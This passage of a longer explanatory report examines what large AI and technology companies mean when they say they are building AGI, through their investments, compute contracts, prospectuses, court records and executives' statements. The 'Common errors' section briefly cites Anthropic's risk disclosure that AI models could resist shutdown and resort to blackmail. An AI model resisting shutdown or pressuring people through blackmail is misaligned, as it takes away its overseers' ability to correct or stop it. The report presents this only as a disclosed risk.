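# What large technology companies mean when they say they aim to build artificial general intelligence

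## The companies, the term AGI and the financial terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for AI that could match or exceed people across most cognitive work, such as reading, writing, calculating and planning. Several of the world's largest technology companies say they are building it, and some say they are building superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at nearly all of those tasks. The same companies are spending large sums on data centres, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI models, and are borrowing heavily to pay for them. *Circular relationships among AI firms* (Frost, Kansal and colleagues, 2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, puts the largest firms' planned spending for 2026 alone at hundreds of billions of dollars.

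As of December 2026, the strongest AI models work as agents, carrying out long tasks with little supervision. They often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved famous open problems in mathematics. Daniela Amodei, the president of the AI developer Anthropic, has suggested that current models may already be a kind of AGI. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) reports her reason, which is that the company's model, Claude, writes code about as well as Anthropic's best engineers. Other serious people think AGI is a decade or more away. Both sides are looking at much the same models, so much of their disagreement must be about what "AGI" means.

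### Who the companies are, and who owns and rents what

The established firms are Alphabet (the owner of Google), Amazon, Meta (the owner of Facebook and Instagram), Microsoft and Oracle. People in the industry call them hyperscalers because they run data centres on a very large scale. All five earn large profits from older businesses such as advertising, online retail, software and cloud computing (renting computers to other firms).

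The newer developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, rely much more on outside money. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, expects revenue of $35 billion in 2026 and made an operating loss of about $13.5 billion in its latest quarter, according to Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026). Former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic in 2021. It took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic vs OpenAI*, but the two companies record sales through partners differently, so their revenues are not directly comparable. In November Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time and raised more than $107 billion, at a valuation of around $1.5 trillion. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) calls it the biggest such sale in history. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite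 company, became an AI developer in February 2026 by absorbing xAI, Musk's AI laboratory and the maker of the chatbot Grok.

These two groups are rivals, but they are linked by investment. After OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27% of it, while the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation held 26% and kept control, according to Jacobs's *Microsoft now owns 27% of OpenAI*. OpenAI has since raised $122 billion, so Microsoft's percentage is probably lower today. In February 2026, Amazon announced a $50 billion investment in OpenAI, with $15 billion up front and conditions on the rest, according to Világgazdaság's *Egymásnak adják a milliárdokat az AI-óriások* (2026).

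Amazon also owns 14.7% of Anthropic, and Google owns 13.7%. Neither stake carries voting rights, and Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter* notes that Anthropic's founders keep control. The two companies' loans to Anthropic convert into shares at roughly $2 or $5 each, according to Infobae's *Amazon y Google controlarán juntos cerca del 30% del capital de Anthropic* (2026), while the public paid $83 a share. Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia also hold Anthropic shares.

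These stakes already add to the established firms' profits. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon booked $16.8 billion of pre-tax gains on Anthropic in the first quarter of 2026, mostly because a new funding round raised the value of shares it already held. In *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*, Siegler (2026) interprets the holdings as hedges, because a company whose own models fall behind still owns part of whichever company wins. That seems right, and it means an established company can profit from AGI without building it.

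The developers also pay their shareholders to rent computers. The table lists some of the largest contracts. The figures for Anthropic's deals with Amazon and SpaceX come from Anthropic's filing, as reported in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Those for Google's deal with SpaceX come from a SpaceX filing, as reported in Huxiu's *SpaceX与Anthropic和谷歌签署超700亿美元算力租赁协议，年化收入达260亿美元* (2026). HotHardware's *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* covers OpenAI's deals with Microsoft and Oracle.

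| Who rents | From whom | Size of the contract | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Microsoft | $250 billion | HotHardware |
| OpenAI | Oracle | $300 billion (reported) | HotHardware |
| OpenAI | Amazon | $38 billion, plus $100 billion over eight years | Világgazdaság |
| Anthropic | Amazon | at least $110 billion, to April 2036 | Hindustan Times |
| Anthropic | SpaceX | up to $120.5 billion, into 2029 | Hindustan Times |
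| Anthropic | Microsoft | $30 billion | Világgazdaság |
| Google | SpaceX | $920 million a month, October 2026 to June 2029 | Huxiu |

Google is a customer for computing power here, but it also supplies it to Anthropic. Google and Amazon sell Anthropic's products through their cloud services. These sales made up 47% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, and the two companies kept about 16 cents of each dollar, according to the Reuters analysis in Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026).

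Frost and colleagues found that 46.4% of AI firms' investment in other AI firms from 2021 to 2025, measured by value, went through deals in which an investor and the company it funded also traded with each other. This figure overstates the amount of circular investment, because the researchers counted a whole funding round even if only one of its investors was also a supplier or customer. Companies also have ordinary reasons to make these deals. A supplier can see how fast its customer is growing better than a bank can, and a customer wants a secure supply of scarce chips. Still, a $100 billion order from a company that the seller has just funded is weaker evidence of demand than the same order from an unrelated company.

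### What AGI means, and why nobody agrees

The definitions share a core idea, AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. METR's *AGI*, a briefing from a group that tests AI models, traces an early version to a 1997 paper on international security, which described machines that could replace human intelligence in industry or war. Beyond that core, the definitions differ. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Google DeepMind, Alphabet's AI laboratory, has defined it as AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks, while its head, Demis Hassabis, wants a system with all the cognitive abilities humans have. The researcher François Chollet focuses on how efficiently a system picks up skills that were not in its training data. Others use economic measures instead of abilities. Microsoft's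 chief executive, Satya Nadella, has proposed economic growth of 10% a year as the test.

A system might write software better than almost any engineer and draft decent contracts, yet be unable to learn an unfamiliar trade the way a new employee would. It would fail Chollet's and Hassabis's tests but might pass DeepMind's, depending on how one counts tasks. Whether it would meet OpenAI's definition depends on whether "most" work means most jobs, most hours or most wages, and on whether manual work counts.

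Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, would drop the term "AGI". She says its differing definitions didn't matter much until recently. When all AI was narrow, and a system could only do one task such as sorting post or spotting card fraud, the term was clear enough as a general direction for progress. Abilities have since risen unevenly, so today's models are past some people's definitions and well short of others'. If abilities had risen evenly, a system would have met all the definitions at about the same time.

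More test results will not settle what counts as AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) makes this point with the dispute over a 2023 paper that claimed to see "sparks" of AGI in an early model. The two sides largely agreed about what the model did but disagreed about whether it counted as AGI. "Intelligence" is a term of praise as well as a description, so people have reasons to broaden or narrow its meaning. Companies have more reason than most, and many of the definitions come from them. Some critics go further and call AGI little more than a marketing term, as Science News reports in *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*.

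One attempt at a neutral standard is *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), whose 33 authors include the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, the sceptic Gary Marcus and Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt. It draws on the psychology of human intelligence, dividing intelligence into domains such as reasoning, memory and perception and adapting the tests that psychologists use on people. But no company is bound by it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) observes that much of the argument about when AGI will arrive is between people who mean different things by the term.

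Superintelligence is also a vague term, but Toner thinks it is still far enough off to be useful as a direction. Anthropic prefers a third term, "powerful AI", for systems that can exceed top human experts in nearly all cognitive fields. That is a higher bar than most definitions of AGI set, and it is close to superintelligence. So a company that avoids the term AGI is not necessarily aiming lower.

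### The financial terms, with one invented data centre

Suppose a company spends $10 billion on a data centre, with $6 billion going to chips and $4 billion to the building, cooling and power supply. That $10 billion is capital expenditure, money spent on things that last for years. The company's other businesses bring in $12 billion of cash that year, after it has paid its staff, suppliers and taxes. Its free cash flow is the $2 billion that remains after capital expenditure. If it builds two such centres that year, its free cash flow is minus $8 billion, and it must use savings, borrow or sell shares.

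When calculating profit, accountants spread the cost over the life of the asset. If the chips last five years and the building twenty, the yearly charges are $1.2 billion and $0.2 billion, so profit falls by $1.4 billion in a year when the company has spent $10 billion in cash. A company can therefore report good profits while running short of cash. Anthropic reported adjusted operating income of $1.6 billion for the first half of 2026, yet Goldman Sachs analysts do not expect it to have positive free cash flow for a full year until 2030, according to Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut*.

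The company might borrow by selling a bond, a loan that investors can trade among themselves. On a ten-year, $8 billion bond at 5%, it would pay $400 million a year in interest, then repay the $8 billion at the end. The interest rate depends largely on the company's credit rating, a specialist agency's grade of how likely a borrower is to repay. Oracle recently paid up to 8.65% on some of its borrowing, according to Francis's *Is there an AI bubble?*, a running map of AI deals. At that rate, the example bond would cost $692 million a year in interest. OpenAI has no rating from the main agencies, which may make its borrowing more expensive. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said the company hopes to become "investment grade", the rating band for safer borrowers, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026).

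The company can also lease a data centre instead of building one. Another firm borrows the money and builds it, and the company signs a lease for, say, $1.2 billion a year for fifteen years. If the rent counts as a running cost, the company's free cash flow that year is $10.8 billion instead of $2 billion, and the loan is recorded in the other firm's accounts. Analysts call this off-balance-sheet financing. The company has still promised to pay $18 billion in total, and it usually owes the rent even if there is no demand for the computers. A compute commitment, which is a contract to buy computing capacity in future years, often works the same way.

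A company that wants to sell shares to the public must first file a prospectus, a long description of its business, finances and risks. In the United States, it does this on Form S-1. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the regulator on 26 October, including more than 90 pages on risks.

A prospectus often gives a total addressable market, the revenue a company would earn if it captured every sale in the markets it names. The figure depends heavily on which markets those are. Suppose the invented data centre runs an AI bookkeeper, in a country where firms spend $5 billion a year on accounting software and $100 billion on bookkeepers' wages. The same product's total addressable market is $5 billion if the company counts software spending, or $100 billion if it counts wages. Anthropic took the broader approach and valued the work of the world's knowledge workers,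 people paid mainly to think, write, calculate or communicate, at more than $40 trillion a year. SpaceX had claimed a market of $28.5 trillion, most of it in AI. Hindustan Times' *See How Anthropic Arrived at Its Mind-Boggling $40 Trillion Market Opportunity* points out that neither figure is a sales forecast. Anthropic wrote of making those workers more productive, not of replacing them.

### Aim, business case and effect

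Arguments about AGI tend to conflate three separate questions: what a company is trying to build, what would make its spending profitable, and how the technology will affect workers.

The bookkeeping data centre described earlier needs about $2.5 billion of revenue a year to break even: $1.4 billion for wear on the chips and building, $0.4 billion for interest, and perhaps $0.7 billion for electricity and staff. That is half of what firms spend on accounting software, a share that would be very hard to win, but only 2.5% of what they spend on bookkeepers. The company therefore has an incentive to seek revenue from the wage bill, whatever its founders intended. Bookkeepers would not necessarily lose their jobs, because employers might pay for the AI on top of wages if it helps each bookkeeper get through more work. But a company that meant only to help bookkeepers could also find that its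 customers dismiss them. The data centre might also break even on something unrelated, such as better-targeted advertising.

A lender to SpaceX can do well even if xAI's model, Grok, never comes near AGI, because SpaceX also makes money by renting out computing power. xAI used its Colossus 1 data centre for Grok, but the company had trouble with mismatched chips and with delays on the links to its other sites, so it rented the data centre to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month (Constantin, 2026, *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*). Alderson (2026), in *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab*, suspects that a real shortage of computing power and a wish to look good before the share sale also played a part. By November, SpaceX was making more than half its money by renting computing power to Anthropic and Google (Udinmwen, 2026, *SpaceX earns billions renting AI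 compute to Anthropic and Google*).

There are four explanations for why companies say they want AGI and spend as they do. The labour-replacement explanation is that they mainly want to sell a substitute for paid human work. The sincere-belief explanation is that their leaders really expect AGI and think building it matters more than the return over the next few years. The fundraising explanation is that talk of AGI keeps investors and lenders supplying money that present sales could not attract. The competition explanation is that each company spends because it fears for its existing business if a rival gets there first. All four could be true of the same company, but they predict different behaviour. If its rivals slow down, a company driven mainly by fear of them should slow down too, while one driven mainly by belief in AGI should not.

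## How to weigh a company's statement about its aims

A company that sincerely expects AGI will tell investors that it is building AGI, and so will a company that merely needs their money. Hearing the claim therefore does little to tell the two apart. A statement is better evidence when an insincere company would find it expensive to make. Five questions help to grade one:

1. Who was speaking, to whom, and what did the speaker want the listener to do?
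2. Could anyone later show that the statement was false? "We will buy $10 billion of chips next year" can turn out false. "We want AI to benefit everyone" really can't.
3. What would the speaker lose if it were false?
4. Does the statement help the speaker or hurt them? An awkward admission deserves more belief than a boast.
5. Does it concern the company's aim, its business case or the effect on workers? A signed order for chips shows that a company expects to need chips, which is some way short of showing that it expects AGI.

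### When a costless message carries information

Economists call a message "cheap talk" if the sender loses nothing by sending it and nobody can check it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) set out the standard model, in which a sender who knows something sends a message to a receiver, whose action then affects them both. In this model, the sender reveals only a range in which the truth lies, and the range is often wide.

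Suppose a company knows how far it has got towards AGI on a scale from 0 to 100, while investors think every score is equally likely. Investors want to provide the funding that suits the true score, but the company wants the funding that would suit a score 10 points higher. If investors believed exact numbers, the company would add 10 to the score it reports, so investors can't believe them.

Investors can believe a vaguer message, "early" or "advanced", with the dividing line at 30. If they hear "early", they fund the company as if its score were 15, the middle of that range, and if they hear "advanced", they fund it as if its score were 65. A company at exactly 30 wants funding for 40, which is 25 points from either, so it doesn't mind which message it sends. Below 30 it prefers to say "early", because funding for 65 would exceed what it wants by too much. Above 30 it prefers "advanced".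 Both messages are honest but imprecise. If the company wants funding for *b* points more than its true score, the line falls at 50 − 2*b*. At *b* = 25 the line reaches zero, and investors learn nothing from the message.

The result depends on the company sometimes wanting less money. A company that always wants more, whatever the truth, will always say "advanced", so investors should ignore the claim. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare explain that talk can reveal everything when the two sides want the same thing and conveys nothing when their interests are directly opposed. The same sentence can therefore be more informative to one audience than to another. A chief executive has a reason to exaggerate to investors, but mostly wants engineers to understand correctly when telling them what to build next.

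Real companies also speak through several channels, and Kartik (2003) pointed out in *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* that lying has worse consequences in some than in others. Kartik's later *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats cheap talk and fully checkable disclosure as two ends of a continuum. The kinds of statement in the table below fall at different points along it.

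### What each kind of statement costs the speaker

Being wrong and being insincere are different failings, and they can carry different penalties.

| Kind of statement | If the speaker is sincere but wrong | If the speaker is insincere |
|---|---|---|
| Interview | Some embarrassment | Little, unless it misleads investors about a specific fact |
| Blog post | The same, with a written record | The same |
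| Mission statement | Almost nothing, since it rarely has a date or a measure | Almost nothing, unless it is in the company's legal charter |
| Earnings call | Analysts ask again next quarter, and the share price may fall | Investors can sue over facts the speaker knew were false |
| Staff memo | Staff trust their leaders less | Staff can compare it with their own work, and may leak it |
| Contract | The company still has to pay | The company still has to pay |
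| Securities filing | In a prospectus, liability even for honest errors of fact | The same, and possibly criminal charges |
| Testimony | Little | Prosecution for perjury |
| Internal papers produced in court | Usually nothing | Usually nothing, but the writer had less reason to lie |

A company can easily break even a precise promise made in a blog post. In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on the safety of superintelligence. The team reportedly received far less, and OpenAI dissolved it before it finished its work, according to Harvey (2026), in *Sam Altman Wrote OpenAI's Principles. The Timing Is Hard to Ignore*. Because the pledge included a number, outsiders could at least notice the shortfall. It would be much harder for them to tell if OpenAI broke its five principles of April 2026, which include "Universal Prosperity" and "Resilience".

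Contracts are the best evidence in the table of what a company expects, because the company loses money if it is wrong, however sincere it was. The definition of AGI that Microsoft and OpenAI negotiated therefore deserves more attention than one from a speech. But a contract is evidence only about its own terms. Anthropic's amended prospectus put its contractual obligations at $895.4 billion, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). A company would not commit to that much unless it expected enormous demand for AI, but the demand could come from systems well short of AGI.

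People who write internal company documents usually risk nothing by being wrong, so the only reason to believe them is that they aren't trying to persuade the public. They may still be trying to persuade a colleague, or just thinking aloud, and lawyers choose which lines the public sees.

### What the law punishes

Under the US Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue if the registration statement, which includes the prospectus, misstated an important fact or left out one needed to keep it from being misleading. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Directors and the banks selling the shares can defend themselves by showing that they investigated with reasonable care, but the company can't use that defense. Investors who sue over an interview, a post or an earnings call generally have to prove that the speaker knew the statement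 was false or was reckless about whether it was true.

Officials also read a prospectus before the company sells shares, a check that podcast remarks don't get. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator, can ask a company to substantiate its business claims or say more about its risks, as The National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) explains.

US law treats forecasts more leniently. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 created a "safe harbour" for forward-looking statements, including management's plans and objectives. It protects a company if it labels the statement as forward-looking and adds meaningful warnings, or if its accusers can't prove that the speaker actually knew the statement was false. A lecture from Duke University (2025) uses this to explain why misleading investors carries less legal risk in an earnings forecast than in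 an 8-K, the form on which US companies report major events.

"We aim to build superintelligence" is a statement of objectives, the kind of statement the safe harbour covers when Meta or Microsoft makes it on an earnings call. The safe harbour does not cover initial public offerings or companies that don't yet report to the SEC, so it did not protect the forecasts in Anthropic's and SpaceX's prospectuses. Under an older doctrine created by the courts, specific warnings placed around a forecast can defeat a lawsuit, which gives a company going public a strong reason to include many of them.

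Courts also dismiss lawsuits over "puffery", optimism so vague that no reasonable investor would rely on it. In 2017 a federal appeals court threw out a suit by Hewlett-Packard shareholders over an ethics code that the company's chief executive had broken, because such codes describe aspirations. Courts would probably treat a company's statement that it is building AI for everyone's benefit the same way.

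How specific a statement is matters more here than its form. In May 2022 Elon Musk posted that the purchase of Twitter was "temporarily on hold", and Twitter's shares fell 9.7% that day. A jury found in March 2026 that the post had misled investors, and the judge upheld that finding in July. Musk has appealed. The $2.6 billion figure in IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Asks 9th Circuit To Overturn $2.6 Billion Twitter Verdict* (2026) comes from an estimate by the shareholders' lawyer.

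OpenAI and Anthropic have also put their missions into their charters, by becoming public benefit corporations. Both are incorporated in Delaware, where directors of such a company must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of other people the company affects, and its stated public benefit. The company must report on its progress at least every two years, but no independent auditor has to check the report, according to CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?* (2026). But on safety and security issues, OpenAI's charter requires directors to consider only the mission.

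Shareholders who hold 2% of the stock, or $2 million worth of it, can sue directors who ignore the public benefit. At Anthropic's offer price of $83, $2 million is about 24,000 shares, which an investment fund could easily buy. Winning would be much harder. Anthropic told investors that its directors have legal protection if they make an informed, disinterested decision that considers all three interests, and very few court rulings exist as a guide. In practice, public benefit status allows directors to put the mission ahead of profit but does little to make them do so.

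### What Musk v. OpenAI brought to light

Musk helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 and gave it $38 million. In 2024 he sued, accusing its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, of turning a charity into a business to enrich themselves. The case made some of the founders' private writing public, which is rare for an AI company.

The most damaging documents were Brockman's private notes. In 2017 he wrote "Financially, what will take me to $1B?", and at the trial in May 2026 he valued his stake in OpenAI at almost $30 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026). Altman and Brockman assured Musk in late 2017 and early 2018 that they were still committed to the nonprofit, but Brockman wrote privately that claiming such a commitment would be "a lie". The blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026) quotes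 the January order in which Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers concluded that the notes "could be read to suggest that Brockman intended to deceive". She was deciding only whether the case should go to trial.

Other evidence shows that Brockman was also concerned about the mission. In a September 2017 email that became public earlier in the case, Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder, wrote for both Brockman and himself that Musk's proposed terms could give one person control of AGI. Brockman had this concern in the same year that he was working out how to make a billion dollars.

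Musk's lawyer said the papers showed "knowingly false assurances" made for "personal self-enrichment", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*. OpenAI's founders replied that Musk had known of the plans all along, according to PBS, and the company's lawyers called the suit sour grapes. Musk's own record is also mixed. In early 2018 he asked to be put in charge of OpenAI, either by merging it into the carmaker Tesla or by owning more than half of a for-profit arm, according to IBTimes Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026).

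On 18 May 2026, a nine-person advisory jury took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late, and the judge adopted the finding. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026) explains that the verdict form required jurors to stop there, so they never considered whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. Neither side can therefore fairly cite the verdict as proof about motive. Musk promised to appeal, but when Mondaq's account appeared, the court had not yet issued the separate judgment he needed to do so, and claims about competition were still pending.

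The notes are good evidence that Brockman wanted to be rich and doubted the assurances given to Musk. They are much weaker evidence about whether OpenAI sincerely meant to build AGI. A founder could want a for-profit company in order to get rich, to pay for the computers that AGI would need, or both.

### A worked example: Anthropic's "Company Purpose"

Anthropic's October prospectus uses the capitalised term "Company Purpose" 42 times, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*. The purpose is to develop advanced AI for the benefit of humanity. The count is almost no evidence of the company's commitment to that purpose, because lawyers define a term once and then repeat it wherever it applies.

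The same document contains the sentence "We cannot assure you that we will achieve our Company Purpose". This too is weak evidence about whether the company is sincere, because a sincere company and a cynical one would take the same legal advice and write the same sentence.

Anthropic's description of its legal duties deserves more weight, since the company would be liable if it were false. It establishes that directors must weigh the public benefit, though not how heavily. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reported that Anthropic also warned that its structure could lead to decisions that "may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests". That warning could put some buyers off, but it also protects directors from later complaints, so I would count it as modest evidence of sincerity at most.

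The financial pledges are better evidence. Anthropic's founders have committed to give away 80% of their wealth, and the company has pledged at least 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*. These gifts are costly if the donors follow through, although the founders would still keep a great deal of money. The voting structure is harder to interpret because it shields the mission from outside shareholders by leaving the founders in control, which they might want anyway.

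Dario Amodei made a stronger promise on 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading. He said the company would pace its work for "as long as is necessary" to be confident of safety and would not bend to business pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, had interpreted the October filing to mean that Anthropic would not slow down unless the whole industry did. The filing deserves more weight where the two conflict, because Amodei's promise has no date or threshold and it would be hard to show that Anthropic had broken it.

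### Common errors

One executive's remark is not necessarily the company's position. *OpenAI files for IPO*, by Eadicicco and Duffy, recounts that in November 2025 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, suggested that the US government should "backstop" the company's spending on chips and data centres, then walked the comment back. The remark may show what one well-placed person was thinking, but a reader would want to see OpenAI repeat it or act on it before attributing it to the company.

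Readers also mistake risk warnings for plans. When Anthropic warned that AI models could "resist shutdown" and even resort to blackmail, it was describing a risk, not a product plan. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, notes in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies going public commonly list a wide range of risks. A warning that AI may displace workers shows that a company foresees the possibility, but not whether it wants that outcome.

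A technology company's statement can go out of date within a week and still be quoted as current. The Los Angeles Times put Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $500 billion, based on the October prospectus, which left the table of contractual obligations blank. On 2 November, Anthropic amended the prospectus, filling in the table with a total of $895.4 billion and adding new text on AI safety.

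## What the established technology companies say they are building

### Alphabet

Alphabet's aim of building AGI came with DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google bought in 2014 for around $650 million, according to Reuters' *Google shakes up AI leadership, DeepMind CEO Hassabis new chief scientist*. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010. In *From academia to industry*, Legg describes their vision as combining machine learning with neuroscience to create "artificial agents with general intelligence".

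Hassabis announced the ambition at a San Francisco conference in August 2010. JPT's *DeepMind and Google* describes him as nervous and stalling before he said "AGI", a term most AI researchers then avoided. DeepMind's founders were also looking for money, and Peter Thiel, who had helped start the conference, became one of their first investors.

Hassabis has stuck to the aim ever since. In May 2024 he told Google's developer conference that DeepMind's goal was "building AGI", according to 9to5Google's *Sergey Brin says ‘final race to A.G.I. is afoot’*. In October 2026 he still described the plan as solving intelligence first and then using it to solve everything else, starting with physics. He has not only repeated this aim for sixteen years but worked on it, even in the early years, when AGI was a poor way to win customers or respect. That is good evidence that he is sincere, but weaker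 evidence of Alphabet's aims, because he doesn't control the company.

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind sets a higher bar for AGI than the company does. In April 2025, Google (2025) used DeepMind's definition, which covers only "most" cognitive tasks, and wrote that AGI could arrive "within the coming years". Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) describes a much harder test that Hassabis has proposed. Researchers would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could work out general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. Google could therefore announce AGI under its own definition before any system had passed Hassabis's test.

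Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, described the aim in more competitive terms in a February 2025 memo to the staff who build Gemini, Google's main family of AI models. He wrote that "the final race to A.G.I. is afoot" and that Google could win it by speeding up. He also criticised people who worked less than 60 hours a week, though Fortune noted that official office policy hadn't changed. Because the memo was meant to make engineers work harder, its urgency is weak evidence of how near Brin thought AGI was. The memo is better evidence that one of Alphabet's most powerful shareholders saw AGI as a contest with rivals.

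At the developer conference that May, Brin declared that Google would build the first AGI. Hassabis, however, called the hype about AGI "overblown" because existing systems were too inconsistent to count as fully general, VentureBeat reported.

Hassabis has since come much closer to Brin's view. According to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026), he put AGI five to ten years away in December 2025, around 2030 or sooner in May 2026, and two to three years away in October. He closed the May 2026 developer conference by saying that humanity was in "the foothills of the singularity", a term for a period when AI transforms the world very quickly. He told Semafor that his team had debated the line beforehand and that he wanted to be authentic about what he thought. His forecasts probably reflect a real change of mind, but he has also acknowledged, according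 to Tom's Guide, that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take AGI more seriously.

The clearest recent statement from the company's leaders is a pair of staff memos dated 5 August 2026, which Google also published on its blog as *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026). The memos announced that Hassabis would stop running DeepMind day to day and become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Hassabis said he was making the change because AGI was "close at hand" and he wanted time to influence what followed. Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, called the work of shaping AGI "vitally important to Alphabet and humanity".

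When the change came, Google still hadn't released its flagship Gemini model, which it had planned for June, and several of the model's leaders were leaving to start their own company, Reuters reported. Fortune (2026) counted three missed deadlines for the model, which three DeepMind engineers blamed on a failure to prioritize coding. Employees told the magazine that the reshuffle moved power back to Google's headquarters in California. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who took over Gemini, reports to Pichai. Hassabis, the executive most closely identified with AGI, has few direct reports and now has less control over the models that might become AGI. He may well have wanted the new role, since Pichai wrote that the two had discussed it for a long time.

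In September, Hassabis, Legg and the Google executive James Manyika used the words "As we near AGI" when they launched the DeepMind Institute, which publishes essays on AGI. *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026) lists safety and giving everyone a stake in AI-driven growth among the institute's subjects. One of the first essays, by Julian Jacobs and Alex Imas, assesses eleven policies for managing the economic disruption that AI might cause.

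Pichai tends to talk about "the frontier", meaning the most capable models that exist. In the interview *Sundar Pichai*, he told Kantrowitz that Google was giving up cloud revenue in the short term to keep computers for its own frontier research. If so, that choice is stronger evidence of Alphabet's ambition than Brin's memo. But better models also improve Google's search engine and other products, so Alphabet might make the same choice even if nobody there believed in AGI.

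Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, is also more cautious than Hassabis about recursive self-improvement, a route to superintelligence in which AI systems build better AI systems without human involvement. Big Technology's *Far from RSI?* quotes him saying that the industry is "pretty far from the end state", although AI agents already help researchers build new models. His caution is compatible with a forecast of AGI by 2029, because a system could match people at most cognitive work without being able to improve itself unaided. But it suggests that he isn't planning for a sudden jump past human ability.

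### Meta

Meta adopted the goal much later. In January 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in an Instagram video that Meta's long-term vision was to build general intelligence, open-source it responsibly and make it widely available. Open-sourcing a model roughly means publishing it so that anyone can download and run it. *The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025) quotes Zuckerberg as saying that he had no "one-sentence, pithy definition" of general intelligence.

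By mid-2025 Zuckerberg was talking about superintelligence instead of AGI. In June he gathered Meta's AI teams into a division called Meta Superintelligence Labs, and on 30 July he published a letter, *Personal Superintelligence*. He wrote that superintelligence was "now in sight", that Meta's AI systems had begun to improve themselves slowly, and that the rest of the decade would probably determine what the technology was for. He said Meta would give everyone a personal superintelligence that knew them well and helped them pursue their own goals.

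Zuckerberg contrasted this with the aims of others in the industry, who he wrote want to direct superintelligence centrally "towards automating all valuable work" and leave humanity living "on a dole of its output". He named nobody, but the closest match among the well-known definitions is in OpenAI's charter, which uses the phrase "most economically valuable work". The passage is one company's unflattering description of its competitors, written when Meta was trying to hire their researchers, so it isn't good evidence about them, although it is often quoted as an insider's confession about what the industry wants.

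The letter has a different weakness as evidence about Meta, because its contrast is much more about who directs the AI than about what the AI can do. Suppose the owner of a small accountancy firm uses a personal superintelligence to run the firm with two employees instead of six. The system would replace the work of four people, even though nobody directed it centrally. Zuckerberg did not write that Meta's AI would refuse such requests or be unable to carry them out. On an earnings call the same day, he defined superintelligence as AI that surpasses human intelligence in every way, and such AI could do paid work.

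The vision also suits Meta's business. Zuckerberg predicted that people would spend less time in productivity software, which Meta hardly sells, and more time creating and connecting, which they can do on Facebook and Instagram. He also expected people's main computers to be glasses that see and hear what their wearer does, and Meta sells such glasses. He may believe all this, but a company interested only in selling more glasses and advertising would have made much the same predictions.

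The promise to share the models changed most clearly between the two statements. In 2024 Zuckerberg had made open-sourcing part of the aim. In the 2025 letter he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source", because superintelligence would bring new safety concerns. Nolan (2025) reported the shift the next day. The change matters for the letter's main claim about "personal" superintelligence. People who download a model can keep using it whatever Meta decides, but people who use one through Meta's apps depend on the company's prices and rules.

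Meta also doesn't necessarily need the strongest models for its consumer products. Kantrowitz suggested to Pichai that Meta had built Muse, its newer AI product, with good models rather than the best ones, and asked why Google couldn't do the same. Pichai rejected the idea for Google. If Kantrowitz's description of Muse is accurate, Meta's personal AI business could succeed without superintelligence.

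### Microsoft

Microsoft first associated itself with AGI in 2019, when it invested $1 billion in OpenAI and the two companies announced that they would work together towards AGI, with Microsoft supplying the computers.

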